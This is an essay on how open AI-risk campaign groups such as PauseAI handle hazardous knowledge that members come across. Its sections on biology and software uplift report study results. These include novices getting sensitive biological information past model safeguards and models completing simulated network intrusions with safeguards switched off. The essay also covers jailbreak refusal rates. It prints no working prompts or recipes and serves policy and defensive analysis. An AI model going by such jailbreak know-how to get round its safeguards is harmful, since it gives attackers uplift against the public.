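# How open AI risk campaign groups should handle dangerous technical knowledge

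## Which groups work in the open, and what is hazardous knowledge?

AI risk campaign groups are citizens' organisations that press governments and companies to slow, halt or regulate the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Their members protest outside company offices, write to legislators and explain to the public why frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, might cause disasters. The disasters they fear include an AI system escaping human control and a person using one to break into computers or build a weapon. People who campaign about such misuse may come across material that makes it possible. A volunteer might stumble on a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, or receive a company's unpublished test results from a worried employee.

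What happens next depends partly on how publicly the group works. An open group is a campaign group that, by default, discusses and decides in public and lets anyone join. PauseAI, an international network that began in the Netherlands, is the clearest example.

### PauseAI and its promise of transparency

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI*, a report for Fortune magazine (Goldman, 2026), the letter inspired the group's name and the institute has become its largest single funder. PauseAI's legal core is Stichting PauseAI, a Dutch foundation set up in February 2024. PauseAI's *Legal Information* names its three board members and includes a policy plan for 2026 and a commitment to publish an annual report. Some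 of this openness is a legal duty, because the foundation's Dutch tax status as a charity comes with publication requirements.

A federation of groups surrounds the foundation. In a charter of March 2026, PauseAI (2026) distinguished informal local groups from chapters, which are formally recognised, mostly national, and answerable for the movement's reputation. Both have considerable autonomy, though a new local group needs approval before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. The network is large for its budget. In a 2026 appeal for funds, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, reported an organised presence in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters, on less than $600,000 since 2023. They also warned that the money would last only until October 2026. The British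 chapter, at least, was still active in late November, when hundreds of people marched through London with PauseAI UK, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*.

PauseAI's values page lists "Transparency by default" among its principles: "Do and discuss things publicly and openly, unless there's a good reason not to." Under this principle, the group's website is open source, and anyone can join its meetings and its server on Discord, a chat service where communities run their own channels. The server matters most here because PauseAI calls it by far its most active community, averaging 100 messages a day.

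PauseAI justifies the rule by saying that being approachable makes it easier for people to feel welcome and help out. Newcomers can feel welcome without seeing a working recipe for misuse, so withholding one would barely conflict with this aim. But the page gives no example of "a good reason" and doesn't specify who decides what counts as one.

In April 2026, somebody attacked the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, with an incendiary weapon. The suspect had been a member of the PauseAI server for about two years. PauseAI reported in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence, and that he had held no role and attended no events. Moderators had flagged one message as ambiguous and warned him. The group condemned the attack, described the server as a public space that people can join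 freely, and added, "We have nothing to hide." Moderators of a server like this can respond to what people post, but they can't know what hazardous material a silent member reads and takes away.

Messages may also spread beyond the server. *Advisory board for PauseAI (closed)*, a Discord thread in which a member proposes a board of expert advisers, is readable on Answer Overflow, a website that republishes Discord discussions on the open web. Deleting a dangerous post from Discord might therefore leave a copy online.

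### Where PauseAI is already closed

PauseAI has never done everything in public. In 2024 it gave each volunteer team a private Discord channel and a shared folder, and in late 2025 it still described Discord as the place where most coordination happened. Its organisation page of March 2026 describes a more formal structure. An Executive Team of paid staff handles strategy and budgets, under a board that approves the strategy but stays out of daily operations. An invitation-only Advisory Council of experienced volunteers meets monthly and follows the principle of "disagree and commit", which means members may argue against a proposal but respect the Executive Team's decision once it is made. Staff record who made each significant decision, when and why in internal shared documents on Notion. Discord remains the space for community discussion.

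This looks like ordinary professionalisation, and da Rui and Fournes describe it in those terms. But it means PauseAI already relies on its exception, at least for running itself. Anyone who argues that an open group betrays its principles by keeping anything back has to explain why PauseAI's invitation-only council and internal decision log do not already betray them. These closed spaces may still be unsuitable for dangerous technical material, since PauseAI set them up to coordinate volunteers and track decisions, and a team channel stays private only if every member is discreet.

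### PauseAI US, Stop AI and ControlAI

PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded it and runs it from Berkeley. In February 2026 PauseAI still listed it among the national organisations in its network. A few months later da Rui and Fournes described it as "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach", and later that year PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of the American leadership.

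Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI US vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging. She also pointed out that the suspect in the Altman case had posted on the global server, not in PauseAI US's own organising channels, and had got no further in onboarding. PauseAI US recruits its local leaders by application, for a volunteer role of five to ten hours a week. So a group with much the same demand has chosen to screen its volunteers, and Goldman reports that the aim is to avoid association with extreme views. Someone who easily passes that screening could still be a person who should not be trusted with a working exploit.

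The split also led to a complaint about a different kind of openness, concerning who runs an organisation and what it has done. On LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write, a commenter under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* found the one-line disclaimer about PauseAI US inadequate and asked for "greater candor and proactive disclosure" about how the two bodies had developed together. A group could publish its funders, internal disputes and minutes and still keep every dangerous prompt private. Arguments about transparency in campaign groups tend to treat the two kinds of openness as one.

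Stop AI is more confrontational. Two former PauseAI participants, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, started it in 2024 after Elmore expelled them for wanting to use illegal civil disobedience. The group says it removed both men in 2025, and five co-leaders now run it, mostly organising protests at AI companies' offices in San Francisco. Goldman quotes the group's account of how the man later accused of the Altman attack introduced himself on its public online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, received a firm yes and stopped posting. The forum is therefore easy to join but has at least one firm limit on content, and a rule on hazardous material would need roughly the same combination.

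Da Rui and Fournes place ControlAI among the organisations that brief politicians and draft policy, which PauseAI does only occasionally. A briefing needs an expert and an hour of a legislator's time, and the expert can choose what to leave out. PauseAI wants to show politicians a body of voters they can "see and count", which it can hardly do in private. But PauseAI announced that its British chapter and ControlAI would host a book launch together in London in September 2025, and a finding that reaches one group of activists could spread to another through such contacts.

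### Information hazards and hazardous detail

The usual name for dangerous knowledge, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility of its spreading, where the information may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". The word "true" excludes hoaxes and mistakes, which do damage in other ways, so a weapon recipe that cannot work is not an information hazard in this sense. Because the definition includes possible spread, it also covers material that nobody has leaked yet, such as a file in a shared folder that forty volunteers can open.

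Bostrom catalogued the harms that knowledge can cause without weighing them against its benefits, so calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because secrets attract interest. LessWrong's *Information Hazards*, a short entry that many people in the field will have read before Bostrom's paper, likewise cautions that excessive controls have dangers of their own.

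The definition is too wide for a campaign group to use as a rule. Bostrom's catalogue includes the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, but also embarrassment and spoiled surprises. If PauseAI counted every information hazard as a "good reason not to" publish, it could withhold almost anything, including news of its own leaders' mistakes. A workable rule must cover less, and two terms from AI safety help describe what it should cover. A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Uplift is the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from a piece of information or an AI model.

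Most dangerous findings contain a claim that some danger exists and, alongside it, the particulars that would let someone act on it. Those particulars, whether a method, a prompt, a sequence or a piece of code, are the hazardous detail. Suppose a volunteer discovers that a popular chatbot will give instructions its developer says it refuses to give. "This chatbot gives weapons advice despite its safeguards" is the claim, and a legislator or journalist can grasp it at once. The exact wording that unlocked the advice is hazardous detail, and so is the advice. The same division applies to other findings that a campaigner might meet:

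| Finding | The claim that a danger exists | The hazardous detail |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | A named model gives help that its developer says it refuses | The wording of the prompt and the model's answer |
| A software flaw found with AI | A widely used program has a flaw that lets intruders in | The place of the flaw and the code that exploits it |
| A biological test | A model gave novices useful help with a dangerous pathogen | The sequence, the method or the practical advice |
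| A leaked capability result | An unreleased model can do something dangerous | The tools and instructions that drew the ability out |

PauseAI makes claims of this sort all the time. It has a public page on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, which it summarises as "How AI could be used to hack all devices", and another on regulating dangerous capabilities. A policy that forbade such pages would end the campaign. Most of what the group wants to tell the public consists of such claims, which is the main reason to think openness and caution might be compatible.

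The line is not sharp, however. A group can say only that jailbreaks exist, publish the full text of one, or choose something in between, such as naming the model, the topic or the general kind of trick. Each added detail makes the claim easier for outsiders to check, but also makes the jailbreak easier to reproduce. Bostrom points out that a general idea may be enough to guide a well-prepared person. Removing detail from a warning therefore reduces the uplift it gives, sometimes to almost nothing, but a group cannot assume that what remains is harmless.

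### The gap in the written rules

PauseAI's code of conduct, as in force in May 2026, contains no rule on technical information. It applies to all PauseAI events, online platforms and forums. It forbids harassment, threats and demeaning jokes, bars illegal drugs from events, and treats sharing someone's private information as a possible form of threat. PauseAI's safeguarding protocol of June 2026 provides a confidential route for reports about people, but it has no rule on technical information either.

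A volunteer who pasted a working jailbreak into a public channel would therefore break no rule in either document. Moderators could still delete the message, and the code allows responses ranging from a quiet reminder to a permanent ban. But the moderators would be improvising, probably in a hurry, and perhaps without the expertise to tell a trivial jailbreak from a serious one.

PauseAI's transparency value allows an exception for "a good reason not to", which on a plain reading could cover hazardous detail. It is less clear who in an open group should decide that a particular detail is hazardous. The Executive Team sets strategy but does not see every message before it is posted. Chapters have autonomy, and some communities talk on WhatsApp or other tools outside the global server. The first decision therefore currently falls to whichever volunteer has the finding, who is often alone and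 may well be excited about it.

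## What does openness give a campaign group, and what does secrecy cost?

An open group hopes that working in public will make it easier for people to join and give outsiders more reason to trust it, since they can watch its work and point out mistakes. It also hopes to make itself harder for hidden backers to steer and to leave infiltrators few secrets to steal. These benefits depend on different kinds of openness, so withholding hazardous detail might reduce some of them without affecting the others.

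### Recruits and critics

PauseAI needs volunteers because it has little money. Its values page says they let it "get stuff done even without a lot of funding". Making it harder for newcomers to attend a first meeting therefore means less volunteer work gets done. One software developer joined its Discord server in early 2026, attended its Brussels conference that February and, by his own account, had quit his job and was volunteering full time by March. But one case is weak evidence, and PauseAI US recruits volunteers even though it vets them.

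PauseAI also wants to be open to criticism and to the possibility that it is wrong about how to prevent AI risks. Critics sometimes correct it. After a march in London in February 2026, PauseAI's leaders wrote that people who had joined because of present-day harms arrived at the demand for a pause on their own. A participant replied publicly that people at the discussion tables had only listed their worries, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march began. A group that admits only loyal members is less likely to hear such corrections.

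But people can sometimes catch mistakes in private too. When PauseAI's national chapters discussed a proposal for ethical investment guidelines, a representative who had worked on climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use such a scheme as greenwash. The representative spotted the problem because they had seen something similar before. A few reviewers with varied backgrounds might catch problems with a dangerous finding in the same way.

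### Hidden interests

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, has listed the secret backers that a suspicious outsider might imagine. They include an investor who wants the group to attack a competitor, an AI company that hopes to profit from regulation, a foreign government, and an investor who wants campaigners to hype AI's dangerous capabilities to raise share prices. That last suspicion is awkward for any group that announces a dangerous capability but withholds the proof.

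Miller would prefer to publish every donation, but donors offer much of the available money only if they can stay publicly anonymous. Some work at AI companies and fear retaliation. PauseAI UK therefore checks donors privately, under published rules. Anyone giving more than £1,000 must provide their name, email address and country of residence. Anyone giving more than £10,000 must also say where the money comes from, whether they are acting for someone else, and whether they have major financial interests in AI. The board then accepts or refuses the gift.

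The public doesn't learn the names but can read the rules and see who applies them, and a group could handle hazardous detail in much the same way. The arrangement is a weaker safeguard than full accounts, because outsiders have to trust the board, and Miller sits on it. He also invites doubters to come to any PauseAI event and talk to people there. A visitor might learn a good deal about their motives, but not whether a technical claim is true.

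### Infiltrators and informal elites

Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance, gives another argument for openness in the Albert Einstein Institution's *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*. He reasons that secrecy comes from fear and adds to it, while nonviolent struggle needs people who can control their fear. He also argues that members keep their discipline better when they act openly, and that secrecy makes a movement smaller and more likely to turn to violence. He concludes that a mass movement needs to be open. Sharp quotes Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's prime minister, who recalled that the government's spies became rather pitiable "as there was nothing secret for them to discover". The argument assumes a country with significant civil liberties. Sharp also concedes that opponents who see a group reveal its secrets may suspect it of hiding more important ones.

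Sharp uses "openness" to mean telling the truth and being frank about "intentions and plans". A working jailbreak is neither an intention nor a plan, so a group can withhold one and still be open in his sense. Nehru's remark about spies also doesn't apply when the material itself is dangerous. A police informer who joins PauseAI's server to learn its plans gains nothing, because the plans are public, but someone who joins to collect weapons advice gets any that members have posted.

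Members of a group that lets everyone in may still be unable to see who holds power. Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, described women's liberation groups that prided themselves on having no leaders or formal structure. She argued that every group acquires a structure anyway. If members refuse to write one down, friends who talk to each other between meetings end up making the decisions, under rules that only they know. The group did not give these friends their power, so it cannot take it away. Freeman also thought organised political factions could take over such groups more easily.

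A campaign group with no written rule on hazardous detail is unstructured in this way. A volunteer who finds something alarming will probably message a friend with technical knowledge, and that friend's circle will end up deciding what to do. Freeman would have the group democratically choose specific people for the task and hold them accountable to those who chose them. This supports giving dangerous findings to a few named members.

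Two of her other principles suit dangerous material less well. She wanted groups to spread information to everyone as often as possible, because "Information is power", and to rotate tasks so that no task comes to belong to one person. But rotating people through a committee that reads dangerous material increases the number who have read it. A group could rotate members slowly and show newcomers only new cases, though the longest-serving members would then know the most.

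### What secrecy has cost biosecurity

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, has a community devoted to preventing catastrophic pandemics. Its members discuss their subject far less openly than the movement discusses AI, because they fear giving ideas to someone who would misuse them. Some complain that newcomers cannot learn what is safe to say. Senior people disagree about this, and explaining a correction may mean repeating the dangerous point. Newcomers therefore defer to a few busy senior people without hearing their reasons. They also tend to work on a short list of approved projects, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. One sympathetic professor could not understand how the community expected to solve a problem whose nature its members could not discuss.

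Experts in the wider field disagree about how much to share. For 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, the careers advice organisation interviewed more than a dozen established biosecurity specialists and printed eleven of their replies on information hazards. They divide roughly as follows:

| Leaning | Experts | Reasons they give |
|---|---|---|
| Share more than the field does now | 4 | Secrecy hides mistakes, keeps capable people out and stops governments from fixing weaknesses |
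| Decide by audience, purpose or level of detail | 6 | Officials may need facts that the public does not, and recipes should stay private |
| Disclose publicly only when absolutely necessary | 1 | Public attention may itself inspire attackers |

This is a rough count of mixed answers from people whom 80,000 Hours chose because it trusted them, so it is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. The reasons these experts gave are more useful. One who favours sharing found it "surprisingly difficult even to define the problem" on entering the field, because nobody would spell it out. Another said that a few people had used information hazard concerns to gain a great deal of power. In this expert's view, those people made too many errors in the reasoning the expert could check to deserve such trust, and nobody outside their circle could check the rest. A third complained that governments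 withhold some dangerous DNA sequences from the people who screen orders for synthetic DNA.

The most restrictive expert worries about attention hazards, the risk that pointing out a danger leads someone to pursue it. This expert recalls that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. The same expert does not think biosecurity should ever be "a populous movement". If that were also true of AI, PauseAI's whole method would be a mistake. One of the experts who want more sharing argues that vulnerabilities won't be fixed on their own when fixing them takes laws and public money, and that a capable adversary can already read the scientific literature.

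The experts disagree much less about sharing recipes. One who insists on talking about threats also refuses to give away "recipes or step-by-step descriptions", and none of the four who favour more sharing asks anyone to publish instructions. Most of their disagreement is about threat models, examples and audiences, which in a campaign group would be questions of argument and strategy.

Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with humanity's long-term future, compiled a digest of writing on information hazards that lists harms from both sharing and secrecy. Sharing can give a malicious or careless person an idea or the details needed to carry it out. Information that is harmless when shared can become dangerous after later advances, and a clumsy warning can lead people to dismiss the risk. Secrecy can slow research, keep workers from knowing the purpose of their own work, put off talented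 people and funders, and draw attention to what it is meant to hide. For an open group, careless people may matter as much as malicious ones, since a curious volunteer might try a prompt to see whether it works.

The digest also summarises an essay arguing that people underrate the harm secrecy does because its benefits are immediate and the harm builds up slowly. Outsiders stop pointing out flaws, and insiders no longer have to justify their decisions to anyone. Secrecy then tends to outlast its usefulness, so the essay recommends it only as a rare, short-term measure. Corey Wood, who did the research for Nonlinear, objects that the essay gives no examples and that private companies hide their product plans without failing in this way. A colleague suggests that the profit motive protects companies from such failures. A volunteer group makes no profits, so it lacks that check on its private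 judgements.

However, a group cannot take back a disclosure, so when it is unsure about a detail, it has reason to keep it secret for some months and then reconsider publishing it.

### The Streisand effect

Trying to suppress information sometimes spreads it further. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued a researcher for posting a photograph of her house. *Exploring the Streisand Effect* (Bradshaw, 2020) gives three causes. A fight over censorship is interesting in itself. The effort to hide something suggests it is worth knowing. And censorship makes people angry, so some people seek out the material and share it in defiance.

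The evidence shows that the effect happens but not how often. Journalists keep citing the same ten or so famous cases, and when suppression works there is usually no story to count. The studies that Bradshaw reviews have mixed results. In Turkey and Pakistan, several prominent acts of censorship caused large but brief jumps in searches for the blocked content. When researchers republished web addresses that Google had delisted, traffic to those addresses did not rise on average, though it did in some cases.

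*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) examines China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014. Traffic to Instagram fell, but many users learned to get around the block, and the same tools let them reach Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked long before. Hobbs and Roberts expect censorship to backfire this way mainly when it is sudden and blunt.

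A volunteer moderator deleting a message from a chat server has more in common with a diving company Bradshaw describes than with the Chinese government. The company sued the owners of a scuba forum over users' claims that its equipment was unsafe. The case didn't make the national news, but it drew a lot of unwelcome attention among divers, whose opinion mattered most to the company. Bradshaw suspects that small, local backfires are much more common than famous ones. Likewise, a hazardous detail needs to reach only a few capable people to do harm, and some of them may be reading the server. A moderator who announced in the main channel that they had just removed a dangerous jailbreak would give those people a reason to look for a copy.

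Bradshaw treats conspicuous secrecy as a separate mistake. A group that boasts of a finding too terrible to describe invites people to look for it, even though the group has censored nobody. Wood thinks the Streisand effect is unlikely when whoever holds the information has controlled it from the start, because there is then no censorship to resent. If Wood is right, a group gains more from having a private place to report findings than from deleting them quickly.

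### When the evidence is the hazard

A defender of openness can accept nearly all of this and still withhold a jailbreak. The harms described so far come mostly from hiding reasons, plans, threat models and the rules for making decisions. A new volunteer needs to know why the group fears a model, and can learn that without seeing the jailbreak. A written rule with harmless examples can teach the threshold that newcomers to biosecurity struggle to learn. Some of the secrecy in biosecurity also had little to do with dangerous facts. One of the 80,000 Hours experts thinks people avoid accusing states of running weapons programmes mainly for diplomatic reasons. A grantmaker in the field blamed some of their own organisation's opacity on lack of time, relations with donors and public relations. A group could end this kind of secrecy without releasing anything hazardous.

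The defence is weaker when the evidence for a claim is hazardous. Suppose an advocate asks governments to stockpile powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people. At $500 each, the respirators would cost $40 billion before storage, and they would expire after about five years. A finance ministry will ask what sort of pathogen would justify this and why ordinary masks would not do. A full answer may require revealing the threat model that the advocate wants to keep private. If the advocate withholds it, the ministry has to take the advocate's word or refuse the money.

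A campaign group faces a smaller version of this problem when a volunteer reports that a chatbot gave useful weapons advice. If the group withholds the transcript, outsiders can't tell whether the advice was correct, and the group loses some trust and most of its chance of being corrected on that claim. Withholding it need not hurt recruitment or make the group less frank about its plans. The group can regain some of both the trust and the chance of correction by showing the transcript to a few independent experts, much as PauseAI UK shows its donors' details to a board. It can also use other arguments, since the demand for a pause doesn't depend on any single transcript. But if it came to rely mainly on findings that only its own committee had read, its members would be like the biosecurity expert who suspected severe mistakes in other people's threat models and had no way to find them.

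## What dangerous knowledge can reach volunteers, and can a warning spread it?

The risk of releasing a transcript depends on what is in it and who could use it. Volunteers might also receive dangerous information other than a chatbot's weapons advice. Bostrom classifies hazards partly by the form the information takes, and four of his types matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea that is enough for a well-prepared person to act on. An attention hazard, which worried the most restrictive of the biosecurity experts, comes from drawing attention to information, even if it is already public. A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate, such as how an organisation works or a person behaves.

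A campaign group might meet six kinds of material:

| Material | How it might arrive | Who could use it | Type of hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak and the model's answer | A volunteer's own experiments, or a post copied from another forum | Almost anyone, until the developer blocks it | Data, and a template if others can adapt the prompt |
| Biological or chemical detail | A chatbot transcript, a scientific paper or a worried scientist | People with some laboratory training, and perhaps beginners with AI help | Data, or an idea if the reader is an expert |
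| A software exploit | A volunteer who works in security, or an AI tool that finds flaws | Criminals and states, and less skilled people with an AI agent | Data |
| An idea that speeds up AI development | Technical volunteers, or talk with AI researchers | Developers with enough computing power to try it | Idea |
| A leaked company result | An employee | Rival companies and governments | Idea, and data if the leak includes methods |
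| Details of people or sites | Protest planning, public records or a leak | Anyone with a grudge | Data, and a template if they describe a past attack |

Using a home address takes no skill, and this is the only row in the table that PauseAI's code of conduct already touches on, through its rule on private information. Few organisations have the computing power to use an idea that speeds up AI development, but they are the ones PauseAI wants to slow down, so their small number should not reassure PauseAI.

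Leaks are harder to classify. When a rival obtains a company's secrets, Bostrom calls it an intellectual property hazard, which would normally be the company's problem. But a leaked training method could also help several competitors catch up, which would speed up the race that the campaigners oppose. Even a leak that reveals no method can speed it up somewhat, because proof that something is possible encourages others to attempt it. The volunteer who holds the files may also face what Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which a person's knowledge makes them a target.

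A group can decide what its own members produce, even though it can't control what strangers post on its server. Bostrom observes that a country's weapons research may end up arming its enemies if the blueprints leak. On a smaller scale, a volunteer who breaks a chatbot's safeguards to prove a point may create hazardous detail that didn't exist before.

### How far AI makes up for missing skill in biology

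People have long defended publishing dangerous details by arguing that hardly anyone can use them. A method for making a virus is little use to someone who has never worked in a lab, and exploiting a software flaw takes skill even when the flaw has been described. Researchers have now measured how much of the missing skill an AI model can supply.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which took place in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, while the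 other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

The AI group did tend to get further before failing, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a pooled estimate, its success on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the internet group, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have more than doubled success or reduced it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

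Some readers took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing something, was the real barrier. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' chat logs and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One task began with a step that required no hands-on skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list. The original study had credited 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials with a correct choice. But many of them had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and the notebooks showed that 27 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four had used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 (41%) did.

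Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. The 41% may overstate the novices' ability, since those who got the computer step right may have been more skilled than the rest, and nobody knows how the others would have done with better advice. But the trial is now much weaker evidence that a lack of hands-on skill would stop a beginner using a current model.

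AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The study had only 57 participants, and answering written problems correctly doesn't show that someone could make a virus. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar effect in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet.

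Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the same study, the models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to ask. A transcript from somebody who did ask well could therefore teach a reader something, even if the same model would in principle answer anyone.

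Readers with some training in biology may be a greater concern than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in the subject may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues saw no clear sign of this in their study, but few of their participants had much experience. An open server could easily include a biology student with access to a laboratory.

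AI companies' own uplift studies are largely inconclusive. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent study, in which the developer tested whether Beam helped novices plan a biological weapon more than Kimi K3, another model, did. Beam scored lower, but the trial was small and the result was not statistically significant. The trial also had no internet-only group, so it can't show how much either model helped.

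Independent evidence is also mixed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) compares two RAND studies. In 2024, RAND researchers found that AI help did not significantly improve attack planning. In December 2025, other RAND researchers concluded that current models could guide users through technical steps towards a weapon. The studies used different methods and measured different things, so the difference in their findings doesn't show how much the models improved over that time.

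Good trials are also slow. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the Hong trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. If a campaign group waits for laboratory evidence about today's models, those models will be obsolete by the time it arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial instead showed a fivefold benefit, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

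### Software, where a model can do the work itself

Misusing a biological method still requires physical work, but breaking into a computer doesn't, and a model can now carry out much of an attack on its own. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

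By December the institute had results from a much harder simulation, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The simulated company, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that the median success took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models went beyond known techniques, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulations.

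Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most real ones. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the result is better evidence that they can move through a network once inside than that they can break in. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test doesn't show the most a model can do.

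The released version of GPT-6.2 Astra has safeguards, so a member of the public can't simply use it to attack a hospital. But a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is more valuable now than when models could do little for a hacker. One that worked on GPT-6.2 Astra might unlock most of the capabilities AISI measured. Such prompts are becoming harder to find. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other, though it found weaknesses in every system it examined.

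A jailbreak also loses its value with time. The developer can block it once somebody reports it, and attackers stop needing it once anybody can download and run a comparable open-weight model. The Decoder points out that monitoring and filters can't reliably carry over to such models, because these safeguards depend on controlling access. In 2025 AISI found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. AISI has since measured a narrower gap, but warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps of spring 2026. Keeping a cyber jailbreak private may therefore protect people for months, but probably not for many years.

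Reports of real attacks are less dramatic than the simulations. In September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agency said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI did make the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

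### Can a group still rely on readers' lack of skill?

The old defence no longer looks safe for software. A volunteer who describes where a flaw lies but leaves out the exploit should assume that a reader with a capable model could write the rest. AISI did not test this exact case, but a model that finds its own route through a hardened network could probably use a hint. In biology, the defence still works to some extent for laboratory work, though the best evidence for this comes from models that are more than a year old. It is weak for planning, analysis and troubleshooting, and weakest when the reader has some training.

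When a volunteer posts a fragment that is a textbook fact, it often makes no difference, because a model that can supply whatever the fragment leaves out may be able to supply the fragment too. A post can matter when it contains something the model doesn't know or won't say, such as a newly discovered flaw or a working jailbreak, or when it reaches a reader who doesn't know what to ask. A person with a very able assistant still has to decide what to attempt, and a public warning can help with that decision even if it contains no technical detail.

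### Zawahiri's message

The best-known evidence that a warning can spread dangerous knowledge comes from al-Qaeda. After the US-led invasion of Afghanistan, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that had reportedly belonged to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. They held a message to Atef, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the organisation. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, quote from it. Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that, despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply from easily available materials.

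The two men started a weapons programme the next month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. A Pakistani microbiologist worked on it first, but he couldn't obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A Malaysian former army captain with a bachelor's degree took over in Kandahar. The invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory, and Malaysian police arrested the former captain that December. Pita and Gunaratna describe no usable weapon from either man's work.

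The message is useful evidence because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he wasn't trying to frighten or embarrass Western readers, and because the programme followed within weeks. But other facts cast doubt on his claim that al-Qaeda had "only" noticed these weapons because of Western worries. The organisation's formal structure, which dates from the early 1990s, already included a committee for weapons of mass destruction. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. In 1998, Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. Zawahiri may have meant germ weapons in particular, or he may have been simplifying the history to win Atef over.

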